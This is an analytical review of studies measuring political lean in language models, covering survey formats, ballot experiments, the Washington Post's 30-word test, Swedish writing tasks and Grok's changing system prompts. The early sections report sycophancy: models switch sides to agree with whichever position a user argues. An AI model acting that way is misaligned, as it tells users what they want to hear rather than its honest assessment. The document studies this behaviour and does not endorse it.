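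Models rarely stayed neutral. In a sample that the judge assessed turn by turn, models had taken a side by the fourth turn in 96 per cent of conversations where an undecided user asked directly. When the undecided user explored the arguments instead, models took a side in 8 per cent of opening replies, but by the fifth turn they had done so about as often as when asked directly. In the full set of these exploratory conversations, the 13 models ended up on one side in 438 of the 494 combinations of model and claim. Some of this side-taking is appropriate even under a neutrality norm, because six of the claims were scientific and the user pressed the model to say which side had better evidence.

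When pressed, models often took different positions depending on who was asking, which suggests that their neutral replies didn't always cover a firm preference. Nogueira and colleagues call a model sycophantic on a claim if it ends up agreeing with the claim when the user supports it and disagreeing when the user opposes it. The median model did this on 50.0 per cent of the claims in direct conversations, where users asked questions, and on 78.9 per cent in indirect ones, where they made arguments. Arguments also swayed models sooner. In the sample, models sided with a partisan user in 41 per cent of first replies to an argument, compared with 22 per cent of first replies to a direct question.

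A follow-up tested the 55 combinations in which a model had stayed neutral through an indirect conversation. A simulated user argued for the claim in one new conversation and against it in another, making 110 in all. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, the model adopted the user's side in 92 of them. Since each combination has only two conversations, the model must have endorsed both sides in at least 92 − 55 = 37 combinations. In those, the model can't have had a hidden preference strong enough to withstand five turns of argument.

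But the same simulated user also reversed 142 of 200 positions that models had already taken, so giving way to an argument doesn't prove that a model favoured neither side beforehand. It would be better to check whether arguments for the left succeeded more often than those for the right on claims where a model began neutral.

The models held some positions regardless of the user. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 kept to one side on 55.3 per cent of the claims in direct conversations, and Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick on 21.1 per cent. These include settled matters such as the shape of the Earth. The political positions that emerged under pressure varied by issue more than a single left-wing lean would produce. Most of the nine larger models accepted same-sex marriage whoever was asking, but four favoured free trade, and Grok 4.2 and Sabiá-4 opposed a wealth tax.

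Nogueira and colleagues also compared each model's classification on each claim between the two kinds of conversation. The classification differed on 24 per cent of the claims for the most consistent model and 74 per cent for the least consistent ones. The researchers warn that a model may state one opinion when asked and behave differently in use. Chance could account for much of the difference, because two runs of an identical conversation gave the same verdict only 79.1 per cent of the time. Each classification combines three verdicts, and if their errors were independent, all three would repeat only about half the time (0.791³ ≈ 0.49). A changed verdict doesn't always change the classification, so measuring the effect of chance would require comparing the classifications from two direct runs.

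### Hidden preference or product of the format

Suppose a model chooses the neutral option on a statement about rent control whenever it can, but picks the left-wing answer when it has to choose a side. The forced answer might reveal a preference that neutrality training had hidden, or the forced-choice format might have created the apparent preference, as Tam conjectures for left-leaning scores in general.

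If a model has a hidden preference, it should choose the same side when the options change order and when the statement is reversed. It should also favour that side when a user asks which housing policy a town should adopt, or requests a speech about rents without specifying a position. If the format creates the answer, the side should change with the format, and the advice and the speech should not lean the same way.

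Balanced advice would not show whether a model has a hidden political preference, because a rule about how to present political views could lead models with and without one to write the same careful speech. Evidence against a hidden preference has to come from answers that change sides, such as GPT-3.5's switches from agreement to disagreement, or from tasks that use a different format but still require the model to choose.

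*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models for social bias by having them choose between two options, for example a man and a woman applying for the same job. In a second version, the models could also answer "Prefer not to answer". Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the extra option had only a marginal effect, since the models' remaining choices were about as lopsided as their forced ones. This would favour the explanation that the models have a hidden preference, because the option would remove some answers without changing the balance of the rest.

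Their detailed results support that conclusion mainly where models rarely chose the neutral option. The imbalance below is the gap, in percentage points, between the two choices' shares of non-neutral answers.

| Test | Use of the neutral option | Models whose imbalance changed by 5 points or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StereoSet (stereotyped sentences) | 0.4–19.6% | 1 of 10 |
| BBQ (questions without enough information to answer) | 80.5–99.7% | 9 of 10 |

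On StereoSet, the models answered nearly the same questions with and without a neutral option, so little could change. On BBQ, they mostly declined when allowed to, and in all nine cases the remaining answers were less lopsided than the forced ones. For Qwen3.6, the imbalance fell from 34.2 to 5.4 points. Forcing a choice on BBQ therefore exaggerated the imbalance in the models' voluntary answers, although those answers were few and may have come from unusual questions. Declining is also the correct answer on these BBQ questions, but not on most political items.

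*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that measured gender bias also depends on answer format. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Mistral 7B had the highest bias score of the compared models when it chose from a list (16.4 per cent) and the lowest when it answered in its own words (1.4 per cent). The drop came mainly from more frequent refusals, so it doesn't prove that the underlying tendency had gone.

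Evidence from politics is mixed. *It's the humans, not the data* let seven post-trained models reason freely about geopolitical questions before choosing an answer. Six favoured the same side as when they had to choose immediately, and the seventh was close to neutral both times. This counts against the idea that having to answer immediately creates the preference. But the models still had to finish with "A" or "B", so they could not give a neutral answer.

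Barmettler found less agreement between two formats that both required a choice. On a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions, 66 models agreed more with left-wing politicians than with right-wing ones. He then asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. The lean on the questionnaire didn't predict their votes, which were centrist overall and varied with the language of the question. This is some evidence against a general left-wing preference, which should have appeared in both formats. But two of the nine models also showed an aversion to change, which could make them vote against proposals they would support in the abstract.

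Writing tasks are closer to everyday use, but most requests for help specify a side. According to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), such requests mainly measure whether a model follows instructions. Requests that leave the side open are more informative, and *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) uses them to look for default tendencies on 107 Swedish political propositions. It counts refusals as an outcome, so a model that declines most requests won't appear to favor one side strongly just because of the few it accepts.

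In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards treating climate change as urgent when the request was neutral, but stayed close to neutral on immigration. The climate result may be partly due to OpenAI's guidance to follow the scientific evidence. The immigration result shows no political preference, but a model that had a preference and didn't express it could have written the same text. Rozado found left-leaning policy recommendations, which are harder to attribute to the survey format and make it likely that some forced answers reflect a broader tendency, although those answers are clearly steadier on some propositions than on others.

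## Does a moderate score mean moderate answers?

Some studies place language models close to the political centre. Trained neutrality is an obvious explanation, but a model can also score near the centre because its strong positions cancel out or because its answers have little to do with the questions. Trained neutrality predicts only some of these patterns, so the individual answers matter more than the overall score.

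### Moderate compared with whom?

Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and American voters. For Congress, they told each model to act as a member of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills from 2007 onwards. They then placed the models on the same map as 1,327 legislators, using a statistical method that puts those who vote alike close together. They made a similar comparison with 16 justices on 1,749 cases, and compared the models with voters on the Cooperative Election Study questions described earlier.

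On the map of Congress, the models are spread between the two parties. (The researchers also call them liberal on a second dimension, civil rights and social justice, but their text is inconsistent about which end is liberal.) Most models agree about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans. Compared with voters, however, the models don't look moderate. All of them fall on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative ones, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

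Part of the difference comes from the comparison groups. Members of Congress nearly always vote with their party, so anyone who agrees with each party on some issues looks moderate next to them. Many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous, and a model that agrees with one of these agrees equally with both groups of justices.

The bills are also a poorer test of a model's politics than the survey questions. Aldahoul and colleagues note that a bill's text rarely makes its political direction obvious, so the models' votes scatter. A model that habitually votes "Yay" could end up between the parties, because the majority party largely decides which bills reach a vote, and control of the House changed three times in this period.

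The rankings add to the doubt. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models when compared with Congress and among the most liberal when compared with voters, while Phi 3.5 MoE shows the reverse. Two good measures of the same political position shouldn't disagree that much. However, GLM 5 Turbo's survey score may rest on few answers, since the model answered only about 19 per cent of the questions when given a reworded survey prompt.

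### Liberal on health care, less so on guns

The survey results also vary by issue. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each model on each issue, using a scale with the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. The median voter is at about 0.30. Across the 2022 and 2024 surveys, about half of the models' issue scores are more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and about 3 per cent are more conservative than the average strong Republican. The counts below come from the published scores of 39 models on the 2022 questions.

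| Issue | Models left of the average strong Democrat | Models right of the average strong Republican |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government spending | 36 | 0 |
| Health care | 35 | 0 |
| Climate | 32 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 26 | 0 |
| Abortion | 17 | 3 |
| Police | 16 | 3 |
| Gun control | 4 | 5 |
| Immigration | 2 | 1 |

A model can score as "more liberal than the average strong Democrat" while agreeing with most strong Democrats on every item, so the phrase sounds more extreme than it is. On health care, 32 of the 39 models have exactly the same score, −0.21, which is probably what anyone would get by choosing the liberal answer to every question on the topic. The average strong Democrat's score is higher, meaning less liberal, because some strong Democrats don't choose the liberal answer to every question.

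The issue scores do show offsetting in some models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's eight scores average 0.34, close to the median voter, but they range from −0.24 on government spending to 1.05 on guns. Its conservative score on guns largely held up in the 2024 survey, where it scored 0.99 on a combined set of gun and police questions, but its abortion score fell from 0.70 to −0.21. Each issue has only a few questions, so one or two different answers can change a score a lot.

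### What the variance of two-option answers shows

Aldahoul and colleagues also tried to measure how consistent each model was across all 46 questions. They coded every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of the codes. They treat a high variance as a sign of ideological inconsistency. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans averaged 0.61, and the median voter scored 0.79.

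With only two possible codes, however, the variance depends entirely on the mean. The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Since both +1 and −1 have a square of 1, the average of the squares is always 1. If m is the mean answer, then

variance = 1 − m²

A respondent with a mean of zero has a variance of 1, the maximum, and one who always takes the same side has a variance of 0. Respondents with the same mean must have the same variance. Working backwards from the published figures gives the approximate split of answers between the two sides.

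| Group | Variance | Distance of the mean from zero | Answers on the more common side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 0.60 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Strong partisans | 0.61 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Weak partisans | 0.75 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Median voter | 0.79 | 0.46 | 73% |

The models' low variance therefore means only that their answers are about as one-sided as those of strong partisans, not that their positions fit together. Because the survey has no middle answer, a moderate total must consist of liberal answers offset by conservative ones. This is true whether the answers come from a thoughtful centrist, come from a person with strong but mixed opinions, or are chosen at random.

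The paper's second consistency measure has the same problem. It comes from a model of survey answers that estimates each respondent's position and how uncertain that estimate is. In this type of model, the position and the uncertainty both depend on the same weighted sum of answers, so respondents who answer the same questions and get the same position also get the same uncertainty.

The formula also changes how to read the finding that post-training makes models more consistent. Falcon 3's base version gave the conservative answer to 17 of the 41 questions it answered, which means a lean of −0.17 and a variance of 0.97. (The published share of 37 per cent includes five unanswered questions in the total and would suggest a lean of −0.26.) After post-training, the variance fell to 0.67. This drop follows mathematically from the leftward shift, so it isn't separate evidence that post-training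 organised the model's positions.

Aldahoul and colleagues write in their summary that the models' apparent moderation comes from offsetting partisan positions, "much like moderate voters". That describes some models' scores across issues, but the models weren't moderate on the survey as a whole. For Congress, Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models' votes as split about evenly between the parties' usual positions, but the median variance of 0.66 implies a split of about 79 to 21. On the Supreme Court cases, the variance was 0.99, which implies a nearly even split of about 55 to 45.

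### What a middle option would add

If a survey has a neutral answer coded as 0, the variance does carry extra information. Let s be the share of answers that take a side. The average of the squares is then s instead of 1, so

variance = s − m²

This is why the variance could separate neutral answers from offsetting ones in the ten-statement example at the start.

Another experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues shows the benefit. They took political questions from real ChatGPT conversations, mostly the user's opening message, and put them to five other models. Three further models classified each reply as conservative, neutral or liberal by majority vote. Across 883 conversations, liberal replies led conservative ones by 6.3 percentage points among the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies and by 7.1 points among Grok 4.1 Fast's, so the net lean was almost the same.

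Their replies were quite different, though. ChatGPT's were 80.8 per cent neutral, while Grok's were 66.2 per cent neutral, 20.4 per cent liberal and 13.4 per cent conservative. The variance is about 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for Grok, so Grok's similar average reflects more liberal and conservative replies cancelling each other out. A survey with two options would not have shown this difference.

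The judges agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.38), and some of Grok's "conservative" replies are questionable evidence of conservatism, since roughly a third of them seem to come from prompts about alternate histories of Nazi Germany. Still, the high share of neutral replies is what the neutrality norm predicts for open answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave firm answers about guns and spending in the survey, was neutral in 79.6 per cent of these conversations.

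### Swiss policy questions and Swiss ballots

Barmettler found that models leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire but voted near the centre on real Swiss ballots, where they also had to choose a side. The questionnaire, Smartvote, came from the 2023 parliamentary election, and Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 elected members from six parties. The prompts were in German and included arguments for and against each proposal, and the models chose between "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no".

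For the ballots, he gave the models the official information on 48 national proposals from March 2021 to March 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. The text came in four languages and three lengths, though his main analysis used a short German summary without the two sides' arguments. He compared the models' votes with each party's official voting recommendation.

For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between parties' positions from left to right and the model's agreement with them, so a negative value means more agreement with the left. The average for the eight usable models was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the ballots. All eight correlations were higher on the ballots, which is unlikely to be chance, though each was calculated from only six parties and none of the ballot correlations is significant by itself. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage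 points lower on the ballots than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. On the ballots, five of the eight models agreed most with a party called The Centre.

The lack of a clear correlation between a model's questionnaire lean and its votes (ρ = −0.25) is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With eight models that score close together on the questionnaire, a relationship would be hard to detect even if one existed.

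Fuller information is the least likely explanation for the gap. The questionnaire prompts included arguments from both sides but the main ballot prompts didn't, so the models had fewer arguments in front of them when they voted. Adding the longer texts also left 81 to 96 per cent of each model's votes unchanged.

Caution explains part of the result. Of the two change-averse models, Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Barmettler suggests that left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will disagree with them more. But the other six models voted yes about half the time or, in Llama's case, somewhat more. Even Mistral wasn't cautious in every language. In Romansh, it refused to vote on 42 per cent of the proposals but approved 82 per cent of the rest.

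Memory could matter more for the other models. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome of 47 of the 48 votes, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side got at most 55 per cent. A political outlook alone is unlikely to predict close votes that well. Barmettler argues that remembered results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with, but they would if one party usually recommended the winning side, as centrist parties in Switzerland often do. He found no significant drop in accuracy for votes held after a model's release, but he gives figures for only two models, with eight such votes each, and GPT-5.4 isn't one of them.

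The proposals may also differ politically. On the questionnaire, the models were significantly left of the parliament in nine of 13 policy areas, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and media. A different mix of topics could therefore change the result even if a model answered in the same way.

Barmettler describes the questionnaire as abstract and the ballots as concrete, but the questionnaire also includes concrete items, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Researchers could separate the effect of format from that of topic by rewriting the ballot proposals as questionnaire items and giving the same models both versions. Using proposals from after the models' release would rule out memorization. Until someone runs this test, the ballot results are good evidence that a lean on the questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks, but weak evidence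 that the models are centrist.

### A centrist persona that still leans left

*Navigating the digital spectrum* gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models, four from the Gemma 3 family and four from Qwen 3. It tested each model with no persona and with five political personas, including a centrist. It also varied the language, wording and order of the options across 300 combinations for each condition. The centrist persona produced scores close to those with no persona. According to the study, this suggests that the models treat their default position as centrist.

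The individual answers show what changed. The study measured how often a model chose one of the two "strongly" options and how often its answer pointed in the left-wing or libertarian direction. Random choices would give 50 per cent on both. Each pair in the table gives the figure for economic propositions first, then the figure for social ones.

| Model and persona | "Strongly" answers | Left-wing or libertarian answers |
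| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B, default | 61%, 57% | 71%, 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, centrist | 21%, 26% | 64%, 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B, default | 79%, 78% | 50%, 50% |

The centrist persona mainly made Gemma 3 27B's answers milder. The model chose "agree" instead of "strongly agree" much more often, but it still usually took the same side. If all propositions count equally and strong answers are equally common on both sides, the lean on a scale from −2 to +2 shrinks from about −0.68 to −0.34 on economic propositions and from −0.63 to −0.53 on social ones. A survey with only "agree" and "disagree" would not have recorded the change in strength, so the two personas would have looked even more alike.

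The model wasn't simply ignoring the persona, since personas can evidently move these models' scores to either side of the economic axis. On that axis, which runs from −10 to +10, a slightly smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, moved from −2.73 to +6.94 as a free-market advocate and to −7.42 as a Marxist.

The models' idea of a centrist may be to the left of the real centre, but the study can't show whether it is, because it included no human centrists for comparison. The centre of the test isn't the centre of public opinion. The test dates from 2001, and a real moderate today would probably also reject the proposition about racial superiority. If the models' idea of a centrist is too far left, training them to sound balanced might leave a left-wing lean in place, because their answers would already fit that idea of balance.

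Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored near the centre because its answers carried almost no political information. It gave strong answers more often than the 27B model, but in no consistent direction, and its figures in the last column stayed at 50 per cent whichever persona it played.

### Which kinds of centrism a neutrality norm could explain

A neutrality norm can explain a score near the centre when most of the individual answers take no side. This was true of the largely neutral replies to real users' questions, and of Gemini 3.1 Pro when it refused to vote on 98 per cent of the short German ballot texts. But Gemini's refusal rate fell to 13 per cent when the prompt contained the full text, and a consistent rule about political opinions shouldn't depend on the length of the text. Barmettler had to leave Gemini out of his main comparison, so the centrism he reports describes only models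 that were willing to take sides.

The norm might also make answers milder where a scale allows it, as the centrist persona did. But by default, Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option more than half the time, which is not a cautious way to present political views.

Offsetting liberal and conservative answers are harder to attribute to neutrality. A model that chose arbitrarily on every contested question, like the coin flip in OpenAI's example, would average near zero on a survey with two options. But the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested gave the liberal answer roughly four times out of five, and their conservative answers clustered on certain issues. Grok 3, Grok 4 and Phi 4 scored to the right of strong Republicans on guns in 2022 and again on the gun and police questions in 2024. Developers' guidance gives no reason for a model to be conservative on guns and liberal on health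 care, so a moderate average made of such positions needs another explanation.

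## Do models with different guidance answer differently?

The pretraining datasets that researchers can inspect have similar political leanings. If commercial models learn from similar text, differences between the finished assistants probably come from something their developers did later. A trained rule about political answers is an obvious possible cause, but developers do many things differently, and the wording of their guidance isn't one of the larger differences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they want balance on contested questions, so their models should behave alike if written guidance alone determined their behavior.

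### The Washington Post's 30-word test

Models with different guidance answered very differently in a June 2026 test for The Washington Post. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, gave six models political questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The article mentions more than two dozen questions, and its percentages are consistent with a set of 30. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level and without using the first person. A reporter marked whether each reply contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

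| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Average (left −1, right +1, both 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | −0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | −0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | −0.07 |

The shares for Grok come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave left-only answers 70 per cent of the time. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, did so 50 per cent of the time.

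Gemini and Grok had the same average, although Gemini almost never took a side and Grok took one in nearly three quarters of its answers.

Apart from Grok, the models in the table differed in how often they took a side, but they almost always took the left-leaning one. Of GPT-5.5's 25 one-sided answers, 24 leaned left, as did all 13 of Claude's and both of Gemini's. We would expect this pattern if the models shared a political lean and had learned a rule about how to present their answers to different degrees. We would also expect it if the questions made the left-leaning answer the natural one.

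Thirty questions are enough to separate Gemini from GPT-5.5 but not Claude from Grok, whose left-only shares differ by one answer. Schaul asked every question five times and had another model classify the replies, and the shares stayed fairly stable. Google and OpenAI both said they couldn't reproduce the results.

### Does the word limit force a choice?

A model can give a balanced reply in 30 words, but not when it must choose between two options. "Supporters say the Electoral College gives small states a voice; critics say it can hand victory to the candidate with fewer votes" takes 22 words. Still, a model that would normally present both cases and then a mild verdict has room for only part of that. Gemini included both cases on 28 of the 30 questions, while GPT-5.5 usually included only one.

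Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect ordinary use, in which Claude has more space for context. To check this, a critic of the test reran it on two of the models, using a language model as the judge and removing the constraints one after another. The first row below is the Post's result.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post's system prompt | 80% | 43% |
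| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| Without any system prompt, contested questions only | 16% | 0% |

The system prompt contained no political instruction, yet removing it more than halved GPT-5.5's left-only share. Its instruction not to give "the essay" a title may have led the models to write a short persuasive essay, though the rerun was too small to confirm this. Dropping the sentence that banned the first person had little effect, although that ban rules out replies such as "I don't take sides on this".

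The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. About a third of the questions didn't meet this criterion. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for doing so. Most Republicans wouldn't recognise support for conquest as their position, so rejecting it doesn't show that a model leans left. The Decoder similarly objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Under OpenAI's guidance, Gemini's two-sided answer to the conquest question might well count as false neutrality.

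The word limit therefore works like a weak forced choice. It makes one-sided answers much more common but not unavoidable, so the Post's percentages are a poor estimate of what users see. But GPT-5.5 gave more left-only answers than Claude in every row, so the format doesn't explain the difference between them.

Counting replies that mention both sides can also hide a lean. On the contested questions, 81 per cent of GPT-5.5's unconstrained replies contained arguments from both sides. Under a stricter scoring rule, 73 per cent of its replies still showed some preference for the left, compared with 30 per cent of Claude's.

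### Writing about Swedish politics

In the summer of 2026, before Sweden's parliamentary election, GPT looked like the most neutral model. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* combined its 107 propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as a blog post or a policy brief. Each prompt had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, and six models produced about 148,000 texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as supporting the proposition, opposing it or roughly balanced.

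The table counts the propositions on which at least half of a model's texts fell into one category when the prompt was neutral.

| Model | Mostly balanced texts | Mostly texts with only supporting arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

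Support here means support for the proposition as written, whichever side it comes from. No model mainly opposed any of the 107 propositions, which suggests that the models tended to agree with whatever they were asked to write about. For example, the five models other than Grok on average supported proposals from opposite sides of the gender debate. On a scale from −2 to +2, they averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act. Grok scored −0.46 on the first and +1.92 on the second, so a tendency to agree can't explain its answers.

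GPT's balanced texts are what we would expect under the neutrality norm for open answers. They also affect the study's comparison with political parties, in which the Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models. The study coded each party's position as ±1 or ±2. A model that scored zero on everything would be 1 away from a party's mild positions and 2 away from its firm ones, so its closest party would be the one with the mildest positions, whatever that party stood for. GPT, whose texts were often balanced, was almost equally far from the Social Democrats and the Center Party. According to the study, none of the differences between parties remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

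Human coders hadn't yet checked the classifier's work, so the exact counts may change. But classification errors probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between GPT's 77 balanced propositions and Grok's 9.

### Neutrality as equal approval

In both of these tests, a researcher or a model decides what counts as balanced. Stray, Yang and colleagues asked the public instead in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). Their study, PARETO, used 20 American issues that depend on values, such as abortion and gun control, and 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts. Each of the 7,434 Americans they recruited stated their position on four issues and rated one reply on each.

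Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are the average approval scores that a reply receives from the two sides of an issue. Stray and colleagues first discard every reply that another reply beats with one side without losing approval from the other. From the rest, which form the Pareto frontier, they choose the reply with the smallest value of

|s₁ − s₂|

This is the point of maximum equal approval, which is their definition of a neutral reply. Without the first step, a reply that both sides dislike equally would count as neutral, and a refusal could easily be such a reply.

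Five models answered with almost no instructions. GPT 5.4 also wrote a balanced version of each reply, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about reasonable disagreement. Approval scores range from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
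| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

The gap between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was largest for GPT's default replies, at 0.12, or about half a step on the five-point scale that participants used. Conservatives liked these replies somewhat less than liberals did but didn't reject them. They rated the balanced replies only slightly lower than liberals did, so lower trust in AI generally probably doesn't explain the gap.

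The first and last rows compare GPT 5.4 with and without an instruction to balance its reply. The instruction removed nearly all of the gap in approval between liberals and conservatives, mainly by raising approval among conservatives, and it lowered approval among liberals by only 0.03. GPT 5.4 can evidently write replies that both sides accept equally, but it doesn't do so by default. This is hard to explain by its training text, which was the same in both conditions, and it suggests that OpenAI's training for balance is far from complete.

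Grok's small gap instead reflects default replies that pleased conservatives on some issues and liberals on others. Those replies were on the Pareto frontier for only 5 per cent of issues.

### Why GPT looks slanted in one study and neutral in another

GPT ranked last for balance in the Post's test and in PARETO, but first in the Swedish study. The studies didn't all use the same model. The Post tested GPT-5.5, PARETO tested GPT 5.4, and the Swedish study tested "GPT Chat Latest", a label for whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to it. The studies also differed in language, country and issues.

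Even so, the results may be compatible. In the Swedish study, the models had several hundred words, enough to cover both sides, and the classifier reserved its "mostly" categories for texts that overwhelmingly favoured one side, so a text with a mild preference would usually have counted as balanced. Participants in PARETO could notice a mild preference, and the 30-word limit in the Post's test could turn one into an entirely one-sided answer. A model that usually covers both sides but tilts slightly left would therefore look neutral in the Swedish study, somewhat liberal in PARETO and very liberal in the Post's test. When the rerun of the Post's test removed the constraints, GPT-5.5 behaved roughly this way.

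GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were at opposite extremes in the Post's test, scored nearly the same on another measure. Phan and colleagues asked models to argue for or against paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and scored whether the tone and framing were equally favourable to both. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent and Gemini 40.5. Because the models were asked to take a position, a habit of withholding opinions makes little difference to these scores. How developers rank therefore depends on which of the several instructions called neutrality a test examines. In Anthropic's test of paired requests, an earlier Grok model scored higher than GPT-5.

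### The same model with another system prompt

Comparing a model with itself under different system prompts avoids most of these problems. The New York Times did this with Grok in 2025, when xAI was frequently changing the instructions for the public version on X. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the developer interface, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date.

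With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. After xAI told it in early July to give "politically incorrect" answers, it answered that the left had been more violent. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

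The number of answers that moved in each direction isn't strong evidence on its own. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. But random changes wouldn't normally divide by topic, and some answers clearly reversed. A business version of Grok without these instructions also gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. System prompts probably caused much of the public version's slant, but they would explain only part of the shift if xAI also changed the underlying model between May and July.

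The instructions to be politically incorrect and not to blindly trust the mainstream media did not mention any party or policy. Fortune (2025) reported that, after a similar change, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". A rule about manner or sources can have a partisan effect without naming a party, and so could a rule about balance.

Gab's Arya may be another case. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested it as a consumer product in 2025. Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots on the Political Compass Test, and the Pew typology quiz placed it in the furthest-right group. In the Post's test, which used the developer interface, it gave left-leaning answers far more often than right-leaning ones. If Gab put some of its conservative guidance in a system prompt, the Post may have tested Arya without that guidance. This is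 a guess. Brookings attributes Arya's answers to fine-tuning, and Gab may have changed the model between the tests. Arya also gave different answers to 42.5 per cent of the quiz questions when they were repeated.

### Apps, developer interfaces and new versions

The Arya results raise a more general doubt about whether findings in this field apply to apps, which most people use, because most of the studies use developer interfaces. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang and Baumann, 2026) compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, including some for social bias and sycophancy. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

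The direction of such differences isn't predictable. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusions and found that ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer interface than in the app, whereas ChatGPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), models gave more hostile answers to psychological questionnaires in their apps, although one might expect apps to have stricter safeguards. None of this work is about politics, but it shows that it is unsafe to assume a model's political score will be the same in the app and through the developer interface.

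Brookings gave the Political Compass Test and the Pew quiz to the consumer versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeating the instruction to choose an option up to five times. Sonnet 4 regularly answered. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused much more often, and when it did choose, it sometimes said the choice was arbitrary. But when Bućan and colleagues gave a similar quiz to Sonnet 4.5 and six other models through developer interfaces in 2026, they got almost no unusable answers.

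The even-handedness prompt in Claude's app could plausibly explain the studies' different results, but so could the wording of their questions. Brookings asked for the chatbot's preferences, which invites the reply that it has none, while Bućan and colleagues demanded a label. Asking the same questions in both settings would show whether the prompt or the wording matters.

The change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence of a trained or written rule than most comparisons between companies, because the developer stayed the same. Still, a new version brings many changes at once, and any of them could affect the answers. A lean averaged over the remaining answers could also miss such a change completely. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed their politics and then pressed six assistants for an answer. Between two releases of one product,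 the way the assistant treated users changed while its average position stayed about the same.

Versions from one company can differ more than models from different companies. Of the leading models Phan and colleagues tested, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest (67.5 per cent) and its Grok 4.3 lowest (48.4 per cent) on a combined measure of even tone and helpfulness. Neither score should be treated as the result of "xAI's guidance".

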